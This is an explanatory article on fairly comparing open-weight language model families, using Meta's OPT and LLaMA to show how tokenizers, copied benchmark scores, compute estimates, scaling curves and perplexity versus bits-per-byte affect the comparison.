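# Comparing open-weight language models across families and sizes

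## The LLaMA and OPT models and what a fair comparison requires

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters outsiders can download and run. Developers usually release these models in families of several sizes, trained with largely the same recipe and the same tokenizer (the procedure that cuts text into units the model can read). Researchers often want to know whether one family is better than another, and by how much. OPT (2022) and LLaMA (2023) are a convenient example because Meta built both within about a year, and the papers that introduced them give enough detail to see where a comparison goes wrong.

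### Tokens, probabilities and base models

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Given "The Statue of Liberty stands in New", a good model puts most of the probability on "York" and spreads the rest over thousands of alternatives. Software generates text by picking a token from this distribution, appending it to the sequence and running the model again. It can also score existing text by looking up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next.

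Multiplying those probabilities gives the probability of the whole text. The product is tiny for anything longer than a phrase, so researchers add logarithms instead. The sum is the log-likelihood:

log P(y | x) = Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y is the continuation under test. If y has two tokens and the model gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.2, then y has a probability of 0.1 and a log-likelihood of −0.69 − 1.61 = −2.30. Values closer to zero mean a more probable continuation. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes how to get this number from a single run. The evaluator joins the prompt and continuation, drops the last token because nothing after it needs predicting, runs the model, and adds up the log probabilities of the continuation's tokens at the positions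 that predict them. One run is enough because these models predict the next token at every position in parallel. On a multiple-choice question, the simplest rule is to score each answer this way and count the most probable one as the model's choice.

Differences between tokenizers make it harder to compare model families fairly. The common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Each developer runs it on different text with a different target size, so the same sentence can be twelve tokens for one family and fifteen for another. The sentence's total log-likelihood is still comparable because it covers the same characters for both families. The average per token is not comparable, and neither is perplexity, the most familiar score for language models, because it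 is calculated from that average.

OPT and LLaMA are both base models, trained only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that its developers have trained further to answer requests. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, observed that when given an instruction, their largest model tended to simulate a dialogue beginning with the instruction instead of carrying it out. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, briefly trained their largest model to follow instructions, and its score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, rose from 63.4% to 68.9%. Comparing one family's base model with another's instruction-tuned model would therefore mix the effect of instruction tuning with the differences between the families.

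MMLU is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule. An evaluation harness is software that runs many benchmarks on many models in the same way. Biderman and colleagues maintain a harness called lm-eval, which comes from the research group EleutherAI. For each benchmark, lm-eval loads the items, turns each into a prompt with a template, requests either a log-likelihood or generated text from the model, and computes the score. It treats a model and its tokenizer as a single system that takes in text and returns text or probabilities. This suits comparisons across families because two models can receive the same characters and tokenize them differently.

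### The two families side by side

Zhang and colleagues built OPT to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which outsiders could use only through a paid service. They copied its range of sizes and most of its design. Their training text was nearly all in English and combined books, stories, news, Reddit threads, and a subset of a public collection called the Pile, for a total of about 180 billion tokens, or 800 GB. They scheduled the learning rate to decay over 300 billion tokens, so each model may have trained on more than 180 billion.

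LLaMA was built for a different goal, the best performance for a given amount of compute at inference. Touvron and colleagues reasoned that a small model trained for longer takes less compute to run than a large one trained briefly. They used only public data, of which 82% was filtered web pages and the rest came from code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and question-and-answer sites. The two smaller models were trained on 1.0 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion, five to eight times the size of OPT's corpus.

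| | OPT | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 125M, 350M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6.7B, 13B, 30B, 66B, 175B | 6.7B, 13.0B, 32.5B, 65.2B (named 7B, 13B, 33B, 65B) |
| Training text | corpus of about 180B tokens | 1.0T tokens (7B, 13B) or 1.4T (33B, 65B) |
| Tokenizer | GPT-2's byte-level byte-pair encoding | SentencePiece byte-pair encoding, numbers split into digits |
| Vocabulary | 50,272 | 32,000 |
| Context window | 2,048 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
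| Weights | up to 66B openly; 175B to researchers on request | through a request form |

OPT's vocabulary size comes from the *OPT* model card published by Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts the weights of many open models. LLaMA's vocabulary size and context window (the most tokens a model can read at once) come from Hugging Face's *LLaMA* documentation.

OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-7B both have 32 layers, 32 attention heads and a width of 4,096, and the two 13B models also match on all three. The families differ in the text they were trained on, the amount of it, the tokenizer and some internal components, such as the activation function and the way they encode word order. If LLaMA-7B outperforms OPT-6.7B, any of these differences could be the cause.

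LLaMA and OPT both have context windows of 2,048 tokens, but LLaMA's probably holds less text. OPT's corpus averages about 4.4 bytes per token (800 GB over 180 billion tokens). For English web pages, the largest part of LLaMA's data, the figures in the LLaMA paper imply about 3.9 (1.1 passes over 3.3 TB, or some 940 billion tokens). The comparison is rough because the texts differ, but one would expect LLaMA's smaller vocabulary to give fewer bytes per token. If these ratios hold, 2,048 tokens cover about 9,100 bytes of text for OPT and about 7,900 for LLaMA. The gap is wider for numbers, because LLaMA's tokenizer uses at least four tokens for "1886", while the GPT-2 tokenizer that OPT uses can encode several digits as one token.

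LLaMA and OPT are both outdated by late 2026. Meta replaced LLaMA with Llama 2 within months. According to *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024), Llama 2 came out in July 2023 with a 40% larger training corpus, a context window of 4,096 tokens and a licence that allowed commercial use. To demonstrate the effect of prompt style, Biderman and colleagues used Llama 2, Falcon, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT-NeoX, but not OPT or the first LLaMA. The models they chose are now dated too. OPT and the first LLaMA remain a useful example because the problems in comparing them are well documented and recur with every newer pair.

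### Copied scores in the LLaMA paper

The LLaMA paper, by Touvron and colleagues, contains no verdict on LLaMA against OPT. OPT is among the models compared, but it appears in only two of the results. One is a test of social bias, where the scores for OPT-175B are identical to those Zhang and colleagues had published. The other is a list of MMLU scores, in which OPT-30B has 26.1% and LLaMA-65B has 63.4%. LLaMA-33B, the closest in size to OPT-30B, scored 57.8%.

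Touvron and colleagues state that they took the other models' scores in that list from those models' own papers. Zhang and colleagues did not test OPT on MMLU, so the OPT figure probably comes from the later paper on OPT-IML, an instruction-tuned version of OPT. MMLU questions have four options, so 26.1% is about what guessing would produce. OPT-30B may lack the knowledge the questions test, or it may have failed to follow the answer format, and a copied score doesn't show which.

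Most of the paper's other baseline scores also come from the rival models' own papers, including the scores on eight common-sense benchmarks and the mathematics scores for Google's PaLM and Minerva. Some of PaLM's coding scores were read off a graph. On TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, even the questions differ. LLaMA was tested on a filtered development set, while GPT-3 and PaLM were tested on an unfiltered test set whose scoring server had closed by the time LLaMA was tested.

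This partly undermines the paper's best-known claim, that LLaMA-13B beats the far larger GPT-3 on most benchmarks. LLaMA-13B leads on five of the seven common-sense benchmarks that have scores for both models. Its lead is 0.3 points on HellaSwag and 1.3 on the harder half of ARC, a set of school science questions. Biderman and colleagues found that changing the prompt style alone can move a model's accuracy by more than 20 points, so leads this small are not evidence of a better model unless the prompts are matched. The largest lead, 17.6 points, is on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. But Zhang and colleagues had already found that GPT-3 and OPT score close to what a model would get on BoolQ by always giving the more common answer, and in that range small shifts in probability can change the score greatly. The 6-point lead on the easier half of ARC is harder to explain by such effects.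 The claim may well be true, but the table is weaker evidence for it than it appears to be.

Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem. They used GPT-3's published prompts and tried to match its evaluation settings, but when they ran GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task, they could not reproduce its published score. They suspected that the evaluation methods differed. If careful researchers cannot reproduce a published score with the same model, there is little reason to trust a score copied from another paper to within a few points.

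Some of the copying was unavoidable. Google never released PaLM and DeepMind never released Chinchilla, so, as Biderman and colleagues point out, Touvron and colleagues could not run either model on their own code. They add that the LLaMA paper is easier to criticise because it discloses more than most, including its method of adjusting answer likelihoods for length. But Meta had put the OPT models of up to 66B parameters online during 2022, before the LLaMA paper appeared, and anyone with the hardware could have run them.

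Copying scores still has one advantage. A developer knows how to get the best results from its own model, and a competitor rerunning that model has little reason to try as hard. A copied score may therefore be more favorable to the model, but nobody can check whether it is, or by how much. The gap between two copied scores reflects differences in both the models and the evaluation setups, and no later analysis can separate the two. Open weights let researchers avoid this problem by running the models themselves. LLaMA-13B runs on a single graphics card. The 65B model needs about 130 GB of memory at half precision, which is substantial but within reach of many university groups.

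### What a matched evaluation is

In a matched evaluation, the same researchers run both models on the same items, with the same text and scoring code. When they cannot treat the models identically, they document their choice.

"The same items" means the same version and subset of the benchmark. The TriviaQA case shows that this is easy to miss. It also means the same worked examples in the prompt, if there are any, since Biderman and colleagues note that the choice of examples can change scores considerably.

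Comparing models on the same text means giving them the same characters, since their tokenizers will split the text differently. The boundary between prompt and answer still needs care. Many tokenizers attach a space to the front of the word that follows it, so if the prompt ends in a space and the answer begins without one, the model receives a split that was rare in its training text. How much this hurts performance depends on the tokenizer. The lm-eval harness handles this by moving the space from the end of the prompt to the start of the answer.

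Researchers cannot remove every difference between the models. According to Hugging Face's *OPT* documentation, OPT's tokenizer puts an end-of-text marker at the start of every prompt. LLaMA's tokenizer puts a start-of-text marker there by default. Using the same marker for both models, or none, would give at least one of them input unlike its training data, so it is sensible to use each model's own marker and record that choice.

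A fair comparison also requires a record of software versions. The OPT-66B model card warns that the faster of two tokenizer implementations does not work correctly, and the LLaMA tokenizer has a setting that restores its behaviour from before two bug fixes. Researchers also need a rule for long inputs, because a passage that fits in OPT's context window may overflow LLaMA's. If the software silently cuts the passage off, the two models receive different text.

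LLaMA and OPT can be evaluated under matched conditions, but this does not remove the difference in their training, since LLaMA was trained on far more text. Biderman and colleagues found that the best prompt style varies from model to model, so a single shared prompt can favour one family by accident. They recommend using the same set of prompts for every model, without tuning them to any one, and reporting how much prompt-writing was done. They also ask researchers to publish the models' outputs alongside the scores, so that anyone who doubts a scoring rule can apply another without running the models again.

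## Choosing which model sizes to set against each other

Even when researchers use the same test items, text and scoring code for both families, they have to choose which OPT model to compare with which LLaMA model. OPT-13B has the same number of parameters as LLaMA-13B. OPT-66B has five times as many, but its training compute is closer to LLaMA-13B's than OPT-13B's is. The two pairings give different score gaps, and which one to report depends on what the comparison is for.

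### What to hold equal

| Held equal | Question | Opponent for LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Which family is better at a given size? | OPT-13B |
| Training compute | Which developer got more ability out of the same training effort? | an OPT model between 30B and 66B |
| Memory | Which is the best model that fits on this hardware? | OPT-13B at the same precision, or OPT-30B in compressed form |
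| Cost or speed of use | Which is the best model for this much time or money per page of text? | whichever OPT size takes as long per page, probably 13B |

Parameter count is the easiest measure of size to match because developers almost always publish it. Comparing models with similar counts is useful to someone whose hardware limits the size of model they can run. It does not explain why one model is better, since its developer may have trained it for longer.

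Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. Developers seldom publish a measured count, so researchers estimate it as

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as a token passes forward through the network. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much, and 2 + 4 makes 6. A match on C matters mostly to people who plan to train models themselves.

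The memory a model needs is its number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. A 13B model at 16 bits per parameter needs about 26 GB, and a 30B model at 4 bits needs about 15 GB, so the two can fairly be compared. Compression may reduce accuracy, but there is little evidence here on how much. Peinl and Wirth (2023), in *Evaluation of Medium-Large Language Models at Zero-Shot Closed Book Generative Question Answering*, tested WizardLM-13B, an instruction-tuned descendant of LLaMA, at both precisions. It answered 52.7% of 110 questions correctly at 16 bits and 53.6% at 4 bits, a difference of one answer. A test of that size could easily miss a real loss of a few points, so it is safer to test each model at the precision at which people will use it.

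Cost of use needs a little care with units. The arithmetic per token grows with the parameter count, so two models of equal size should run at about the same speed per token. But LLaMA's tokenizer probably cuts the same English text into some 15% more tokens than OPT's does, going by the bytes-per-token figures for the two training sets. Seconds or dollars per thousand characters is therefore a better measure than tokens per second. (Newer models that write out long reasoning before they answer add a further cost, the length of the reasoning.)

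The basis for matching models also favours one design goal over another. DeepMind's Chinchilla work recommended training a 10B model on about 200 billion tokens to make the best use of a fixed training budget. Touvron and colleagues, who prioritised low running costs, found that their 7B LLaMA model was still improving after a trillion tokens. LLaMA should therefore look best when models are matched on parameters or running costs, while matching on training compute is a harder test for it.

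### LLaMA against OPT by parameters and by compute

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collects scores for 77 base models from 21 families, including the eight OPT sizes up to 66B and all four LLaMA sizes. Most come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, for which Hugging Face ran many models through one harness. Where the leaderboard lacked a score, Ruan and colleagues ran lm-eval themselves with the leaderboard's settings. These scores come close to a matched evaluation, unlike the copied scores in the LLaMA paper.

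The table below gives some of their scores in percent, with compute in units of 10²¹ operations. ARC-Challenge is the harder part of ARC. In HellaSwag a model picks the likeliest continuation of a short passage, and in WinoGrande it works out which of two nouns a sentence refers to. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems.

| Model | Compute as listed | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | MMLU | HumanEval |
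|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 7.2 | 39.2 | 68.7 | 66.0 | 24.6 | 0.6 |
| OPT-13B | 14.0 | 39.9 | 71.2 | 68.5 | 24.9 | 0.6 |
| OPT-66B | 71.3 | 46.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 | 27.0 | 1.2 |
| LLaMA-7B | 40.2 | 50.9 | 77.8 | 71.4 | 35.7 | 12.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 78.0 | 56.1 | 80.9 | 76.2 | 47.6 | 15.9 |
| LLaMA-33B | 273.0 | 61.4 | 84.7 | 80.0 | 58.5 | 20.7 |
| LLaMA-65B | 547.7 | 63.5 | 86.1 | 82.6 | 63.9 | 23.2 |

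LLaMA-7B and OPT-6.7B have about the same number of parameters, but LLaMA-7B has more than five times the listed training compute. It scores 11.8 points higher on ARC-Challenge and 9.2 higher on HellaSwag. LLaMA-13B and OPT-66B have nearly equal listed compute, and LLaMA-13B scores 9.8 and 4.7 points higher on the same benchmarks. Matching compute instead of size roughly halves the HellaSwag gap but shrinks the ARC gap by only about a sixth. This suggests that longer training explains a good part of LLaMA's lead on HellaSwag and less of its lead on ARC, although a gap between low scores is not strictly comparable to a gap between high scores.

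LLaMA-7B also beats OPT-66B, a model ten times its size, by 4.6 points on ARC-Challenge and 1.6 on HellaSwag. The HellaSwag margin is small enough that a different prompt might reverse it.

The last two columns deserve less weight. OPT's MMLU scores are close to chance, and the doubt about the answer format applies here too. Its HumanEval scores are near zero at every size, and the training data is a likely cause. Zhang and colleagues list no code collection among their sources, whereas 4.5% of LLaMA's data came from GitHub. Choosing different model sizes can't correct for one family having seen very little code in training.

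### How many tokens OPT trained on

The compute listed for OPT is calculated from the 180 billion tokens in its corpus. If training ran for all 300 billion tokens in the learning-rate schedule, every OPT figure in that column is too low.

All OPT models trained on 300 billion tokens, of which 180 billion were unique, according to *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022). The team, several of whom worked at Meta, obtained OPT's intermediate checkpoints from its developers. Their list of training steps supports the total. OPT-6.7B took 150,000 steps of 2 million tokens each, while the 13B and 30B models took 75,000 steps of 4 million, which is 300 billion tokens in each case. They do not itemise the 66B model, so for that size the figure rests on their general statement.

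With 300 billion tokens, 6ND gives 12.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs for OPT-6.7B and 118.8 × 10²¹ for OPT-66B. OPT-66B and LLaMA-13B are then no longer near-equal in compute, since OPT-66B used about one and a half times as much and still scored lower. LLaMA-7B also beat OPT-66B, with about a third of its compute. At equal parameters, the correction cuts LLaMA-7B's compute advantage over OPT-6.7B from 5.6-fold to 3.3-fold. Overall, the correction strengthens the case that LLaMA's recipe made better use of compute, and weakens the idea that LLaMA won only because Meta trained it for so much longer.

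Hardware records offer a rough check on the 6ND estimate. For OPT-175B, the estimate is 3.15 × 10²³ operations, while *OPT-175B*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's website, cites Meta's training log for a total of 4.3 × 10²³. Multiplying the 809,472 GPU-hours that Touvron and colleagues estimate for that run by the highest rate per GPU that Zhang and colleagues report, 147 trillion operations per second, also gives about 4.3 × 10²³. A total calculated this way would be an upper bound, since it assumes the hardware ran at its highest rate throughout, even during time lost to dozens of failures and restarts. For the four LLaMA models, dividing 6ND by the reported GPU-hours gives 135 to 160 trillion operations per second, which is plausible for the same type of GPU. The estimate seems good to within a few tens of percent, so the difference between 71 and 78 matters little.

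6ND also gives the same weight to repeated tokens as to new ones. Two-fifths of OPT's training tokens were repeats, and Xia and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on non-repeating data did consistently better. LLaMA was trained on most of its text only once, so some of its lead over OPT at equal compute may come from less repetition in its training data.

Token counts also exaggerate how much more text LLaMA was trained on, because the tokenizers differ. OPT's 300 billion tokens amount to about 1.3 TB. The dataset sizes in the LLaMA paper imply about 3.7 bytes per token over the whole mixture, so a trillion LLaMA tokens is about 3.7 TB. LLaMA-7B was therefore trained on 3.3 times as many tokens as OPT-6.7B but only about 2.8 times as much text. Tokens are the right unit for comparing compute, because the network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each one, but bytes are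 better for comparing the amount of training text.

### Comparing curves instead of single models

A pair of models shows the gap at one point. With several sizes in each family, researchers can fit a line to each and compare the lines. Ruan and colleagues propose the following relation for a model m in a family f:

S_m ≈ θ_f log C_m + ν_f

Here C is training compute and S is the model's capability. The slope θ_f is how much capability the family gains each time compute grows by a fixed factor, and ν_f sets the height of the line. If two families share a slope, the one with the higher ν is ahead by the same margin at any amount of compute. If the slopes differ, the lines cross and the better family depends on the scale, which someone who tested only one pair of models would not find out.

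To get S, they applied principal component analysis to the 77 models' scores on eight benchmarks. This method finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first component explains nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three explain about 97%. The first is close to a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, the second gives most weight to mathematics and code, and the third gives most weight to programming. Within each family whose recipe stayed the same across sizes, the first component rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with an R² (the share of variation the line accounts for) above 0.9.

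The lines can also be used to estimate how much compute one family would need to match a model from another. Ruan and colleagues do this with Llama 2 as the reference family. For a crude version with OPT, a straight line through OPT-13B and OPT-66B on ARC-Challenge rises about 9 points for every tenfold increase in compute. To reach LLaMA-7B's 50.9%, OPT would need about 3.2 times the compute of OPT-66B, or some 380 units against LLaMA-7B's 40. The same calculation on HellaSwag gives about 200 units. OPT would therefore need roughly five to ten times LLaMA-7B's compute to match its scores.

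That range is wide because the answer depends heavily on the benchmark. It is also an extrapolation, since the weakest LLaMA model in the table scores higher than the strongest OPT model, so it is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

There is decent evidence that S carries over between families better than raw compute does. Ruan and colleagues fitted their model on 47 smaller models and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones on tasks outside the original eight benchmarks. The components predicted these scores with much lower error than training compute did, which they attributed to compute not being comparable across families. The components also did better than compute on 20 models released after Ruan and colleagues had published their predictions.

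A single number for "ability per unit of compute" hides uneven performance across benchmarks. Microsoft's Phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion parameters and a listed compute of 1.2 units, scores 52.9% on ARC-Challenge, higher than OPT-66B, but its 63.8% on HellaSwag is below OPT-6.7B. Microsoft trained the Phi models on synthetic text, and the 6ND estimate leaves out the compute used to generate it.

### Too few sizes and saturated benchmarks

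Most open families come in three to five sizes, which Ruan and colleagues consider too few for reliable predictions. With so few points, a smooth but steep rise can look like a sudden jump. A high R² is also weak evidence, because a straight-line fit to any three evenly spaced points, each higher than the last, has an R² of at least 0.75, whatever the true shape of the curve. LLaMA has four sizes, and the two larger ones also trained on more tokens, so its trend line mixes the effects of more parameters and longer training.

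One way round this is to borrow scaling parameters estimated from other families. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2025), by researchers at MIT and IBM, families are often similar enough that a single small model, combined with these parameters, can predict how a larger model with the same architecture will behave. This saves a great deal of money for developers forecasting a training run. It is less helpful for deciding whether LLaMA scales better than OPT, because borrowing the slope assumes part of the answer.

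A benchmark can separate two model families only at sizes where both score well above its floor and well below its ceiling. Llama-3-70B had 7.5 times the training compute of Llama-2-70B, but they scored 88.0% and 87.3% on HellaSwag, which had little room left for improvement. On MMLU, the same pair scored 79.2% and 69.8%. The OPT models are near the floor on MMLU. OPT-66B is 500 times larger than OPT-125M but scores 27.0% against 26.0%, while their HellaSwag scores are 76.3% and 31.5%. Ruan and colleagues recommend their first component partly because it rises smoothly over at least five orders of magnitude of compute.

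With few sizes and a small test, even the ranking of models within a family can be wrong. Peinl and Wirth wrote 110 questions on topics such as everyday knowledge, basic physics and metaphors, had each model answer without access to documents, and graded the answers by hand.

| Size | OPT | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B / 7B | 18.2% | 32.7% |
| 13B | 10.9% | 38.2% |
| 30B / 33B | 11.8% | 33.6% |
| 66B / 65B | 30.0% | no usable answers |

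Their results only half support their claim that the 30B models of both families did worse than the smaller ones. OPT-30B did worse than OPT-6.7B, and LLaMA-33B (which they call 30B) did worse than LLaMA-13B, but each beat the other smaller model in its family by one question. The drops were seven and five questions out of 110, which could easily be due to chance.

Peinl and Wirth attribute this to the 30B models having too little training for their size. That explanation fits LLaMA badly, because LLaMA-33B was trained on more tokens than LLaMA-13B and beats it on every benchmark in Ruan and colleagues' table. They also say technical faults are possible when a model is spread over several GPUs. Their LLaMA-65B only repeated the questions, which suggests that something was wrong with at least one model or its setup. Running every available size in a cross-family comparison makes odd results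 easier to spot. If Peinl and Wirth had tested only the 13B models, LLaMA's lead would have been 27 points, and with only the 7B models it would have been 14.5.

The LLaMA paper has a similar reversal. In its zero-shot tests, where the prompt contains no worked examples, LLaMA-33B scored 57.8% on ARC-Challenge and LLaMA-65B scored 56.0%. On the leaderboard's version of the benchmark, the 65B model is ahead, 63.5% to 61.4%. The weights are the same in both cases, so the ranking changed because the questions were presented differently.

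### Mixture-of-experts models and newer families

OPT and LLaMA are dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Such a model has two sizes, its total parameters and the active parameters it uses for each token. The total determines how much memory the model needs, because the router may pick any expert for the next token, and the active parameters determine the arithmetic per token. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B has about 47 billion parameters in total and about 13 billion active.

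Whether models are compared by arithmetic or by memory can change which one looks better. Qwen-14B, a dense model from Alibaba, does about as much arithmetic per token as Mixtral. In Ruan and colleagues' table, Mixtral leads it by 71.9% to 67.7% on MMLU and by 66.4% to 58.3% on ARC-Challenge. Yi-34B, a dense model from the Chinese company 01.AI, takes up less memory than Mixtral. It scores higher than Mixtral on MMLU (76.4%) but lower on ARC-Challenge (64.6%). So Mixtral looks clearly better to someone limited by arithmetic and about even to someone limited by memory.

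In the 6ND estimate of training compute, N should be the active parameter count, since the inactive experts do no computation on a token. Using the total would overstate Mixtral's compute more than threefold. But nobody outside Mistral can calculate its training compute. Ruan and colleagues list no compute for Mixtral or the dense Mistral-7B because they found no public token count. Researchers have to compare families like these by parameters, memory or running cost instead.

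Comparisons between models with similar parameter counts are harder to interpret when the models were released further apart. Llama-3-8B (2024) scores 66.5% on MMLU, against 35.7% for LLaMA-7B a year earlier. But Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, which brings its compute to 720 units, 18 times LLaMA-7B's. LLaMA-65B is a closer match on compute, at 548 units. Llama-3-8B scores 2.6 points higher than LLaMA-65B on MMLU, but 4.1 points lower on HellaSwag and 5.5 lower on WinoGrande. Between these two generations, ability per parameter rose steeply on MMLU, while ability per unit of compute hardly changed on these benchmarks. Even the MMLU gain is uncertain, since the newer model's training data is more likely to include the test questions, and Ruan and colleagues do not correct for that.

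### Matching by how well the models predict text

Researchers could also compare models that have equal perplexity, as results from Xia and colleagues suggest. They tested saved checkpoints of six OPT sizes, from 125M to 175B, on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, with two worked examples in each prompt. A checkpoint's perplexity on held-out text strongly predicted its accuracy, whatever its size, and a large model partway through training scored about the same as a smaller one with equal perplexity. Xia and colleagues conclude that perplexity predicts a model's behavior better than its size or training compute does.

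Matching LLaMA and OPT models on perplexity would show whether either does better on tasks when both predict ordinary text equally well. If neither did, LLaMA's advantage would come from predicting text better for its size, not from a separate ability to answer questions. But all the models in that study shared one tokenizer and one training corpus, so researchers would first need a measure of prediction that is comparable across the two families.

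## Measuring perplexity on the same text

To compare how well OPT and LLaMA predict text, researchers sum each model's loss over the same text and divide by a length that does not depend on the tokenizer, usually the number of bytes. Most mistakes come from summing the losses differently for the two models.

### From perplexity to bits per byte

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token:

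PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) )

The sum runs over all N tokens in the text. The total negative log-likelihood is the model's loss on the text, measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each) if the logarithms are natural. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 11 tokens would have a perplexity of 11, so perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. For a test set of many documents, evaluators add up the losses and the token counts before dividing, so long documents count for more than short ones.

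Dividing the total loss by the number of tokens, N, makes perplexity depend on the tokenizer. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, assigning it the same probability, but one tokenizer produces twice as many tokens as the other. The model with more tokens has half the loss per token, so its perplexity is the square root of the other's, for example 4 instead of 16.

Differences between tokenizers can also reverse a ranking. For example, model A might split a 4,000-byte text into 1,000 tokens with a total loss of 2,400 nats, while model B splits it into 800 tokens with a total loss of 2,240 nats. B gave the text a higher probability, since its total loss is 160 nats lower. But B's perplexity is exp(2.8) = 16.4 and A's is only exp(2.4) = 11.0, because B's loss is averaged over fewer tokens.

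Bits per byte uses the same sum but divides by the length of the text in bytes:

BPB = −(1 / (B ln 2)) Σ ln p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

B is the number of bytes in the text under UTF-8, the standard encoding, in which an English letter takes one byte. Dividing by ln 2 turns nats into bits. The version of this formula in the appendix by Biderman and colleagues has an extra minus sign, which would make every score negative. Model A gets 0.866 and model B gets 0.808, so model B does better. A compressor using model A's predictions could store the 4,000 bytes in about 433 bytes, and one using model B's could store them in about 404.

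A published perplexity can be converted if the token count is known:

BPB = (N / B) × log₂ PPL

For model A this gives 0.25 × 3.46 = 0.866 again. N and B have to come from the text that was scored. An average bytes per token from another corpus may be off by 5%, which would put the converted score off by 5% too. The gap between A and B is only 7%.

Bits per byte works for comparing models on one language, but not for comparing a model's scores across languages. According to *Apples to Apples* (2026), a Khmer character typically takes three bytes, so the total bits for the same content are divided by more bytes. The next section covers whether bits per byte is fully neutral between tokenizers even for English.

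### Scoring the text

Both models need to be scored on the same file, byte for byte, which is easy to get wrong because popular test sets circulate in several versions. In the Penn Treebank, a set of 1989 newspaper articles, the distributors replaced uncommon words with an "unknown" marker. WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles, comes in a "raw" version. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* uses that version in its worked example and joins all the articles into one long string with blank lines between them, while other evaluators score each article separately. Hosted datasets can change over time, so it is safer to record the exact version.

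Each model's own tokenizer then encodes the file. Some tokenizers alter spaces or drop characters, so a quick check is to decode the tokens and compare the result with the original text. Otherwise, a model could get a better score per byte because the byte count includes characters it never had to predict.

A model predicts each token from earlier ones, so evaluators usually put the model's beginning-of-sequence token before the text to give the first token some context. This added token isn't scored and doesn't count toward the loss or the byte count. Some tokenizers don't insert it, in which case the evaluation software has to. If the evaluator instead leaves the first token of the text unscored, its bytes should be excluded from the byte count. These choices matter little for a long article, but in a ten-token chat message the first token is a tenth of the tokens and often the hardest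 to predict.

The evaluator then adds up the log-likelihoods of all the tokens and divides by the number of bytes in the text. Rounding errors accumulate over hundreds of thousands of tokens, so it helps to calculate the probabilities at higher precision than the weights. *JARQ* (2026), a paper on compressing models, kept the weights at 16 bits and computed the final outputs and the loss at 32 bits.

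Both models should be base models. Further training usually raises a model's perplexity even when people rate its answers more highly, according to the *Perplexity* page in the documentation of llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on ordinary computers. An instruction-tuned LLaMA could therefore have higher perplexity than a base OPT and still be much more useful.

### Documents longer than the context window

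OPT and LLaMA can process 2,048 tokens at once, so longer documents must be split. Biderman and colleagues use a 4,500-token document as an example. In the simplest method, the model processes it in three non-overlapping windows, scoring tokens 1 to 2,048, then 2,049 to 4,096, then the remaining 404. The software then adds the three losses.

The model loses its earlier context at the start of each new window. It has to predict token 2,049 from token 2,048 alone, although 2,048 tokens of the document come before it. Early tokens in a window are much harder to predict than later ones, a problem that *Shortformer* (2020) named the early token curse. A model with an 8,192-token window would read this document in one pass. On long documents, non-overlapping windows therefore favour models with longer context windows. This is fair when comparing how well models handle long documents in practice,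 but it distorts a comparison of how well they predict text from a given amount of context.

Sliding windows reduce the problem. Each new window starts before the previous one ends, and the model rereads the overlap as context but is scored only on the new tokens. The stride is the number of tokens the window moves each time. The options for the 4,500-token document are as follows.

| Stride | Passes through the model | Least context for a token after the first window |
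|---|---|---|
| 2,048 (no overlap) | 3 | 1 token |
| 1,024 | 4 | 1,025 tokens |
| 512 | 6 | 1,537 tokens |
| 1 | 2,453 | 2,048 tokens |

A stride of half the window seems a good compromise, since it takes at most about twice the compute of non-overlapping windows and gives every token after the first window at least half a window of context. Biderman and colleagues still use non-overlapping windows in lm-eval for speed and consistency, and note that the curse affects a smaller share of tokens as windows grow.

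A report of a sliding-window score should describe the exact calculation, because the name covers more than one. The Hugging Face guide masks the overlapping tokens so that each token counts once. *Rethinking Perplexity* (2026) describes a version that averages the loss within every overlapping window and then averages the results across windows, so most tokens count many times, each time with a different amount of context. The two methods can give different scores for the same model and text.

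A full window probably holds less text for LLaMA than for OPT, so LLaMA restarts with an empty context about 15% more often on a long document, and its predictions have less text to draw on. The restarts themselves probably matter little here. If each one added 30 nats to the total loss, an invented figure, both models' scores would rise by about 0.005 bits per byte, and the two increases would differ by less than 0.001. With 512-token windows, the increase would be about 0.02, a third of the gap between A and B in the worked example.

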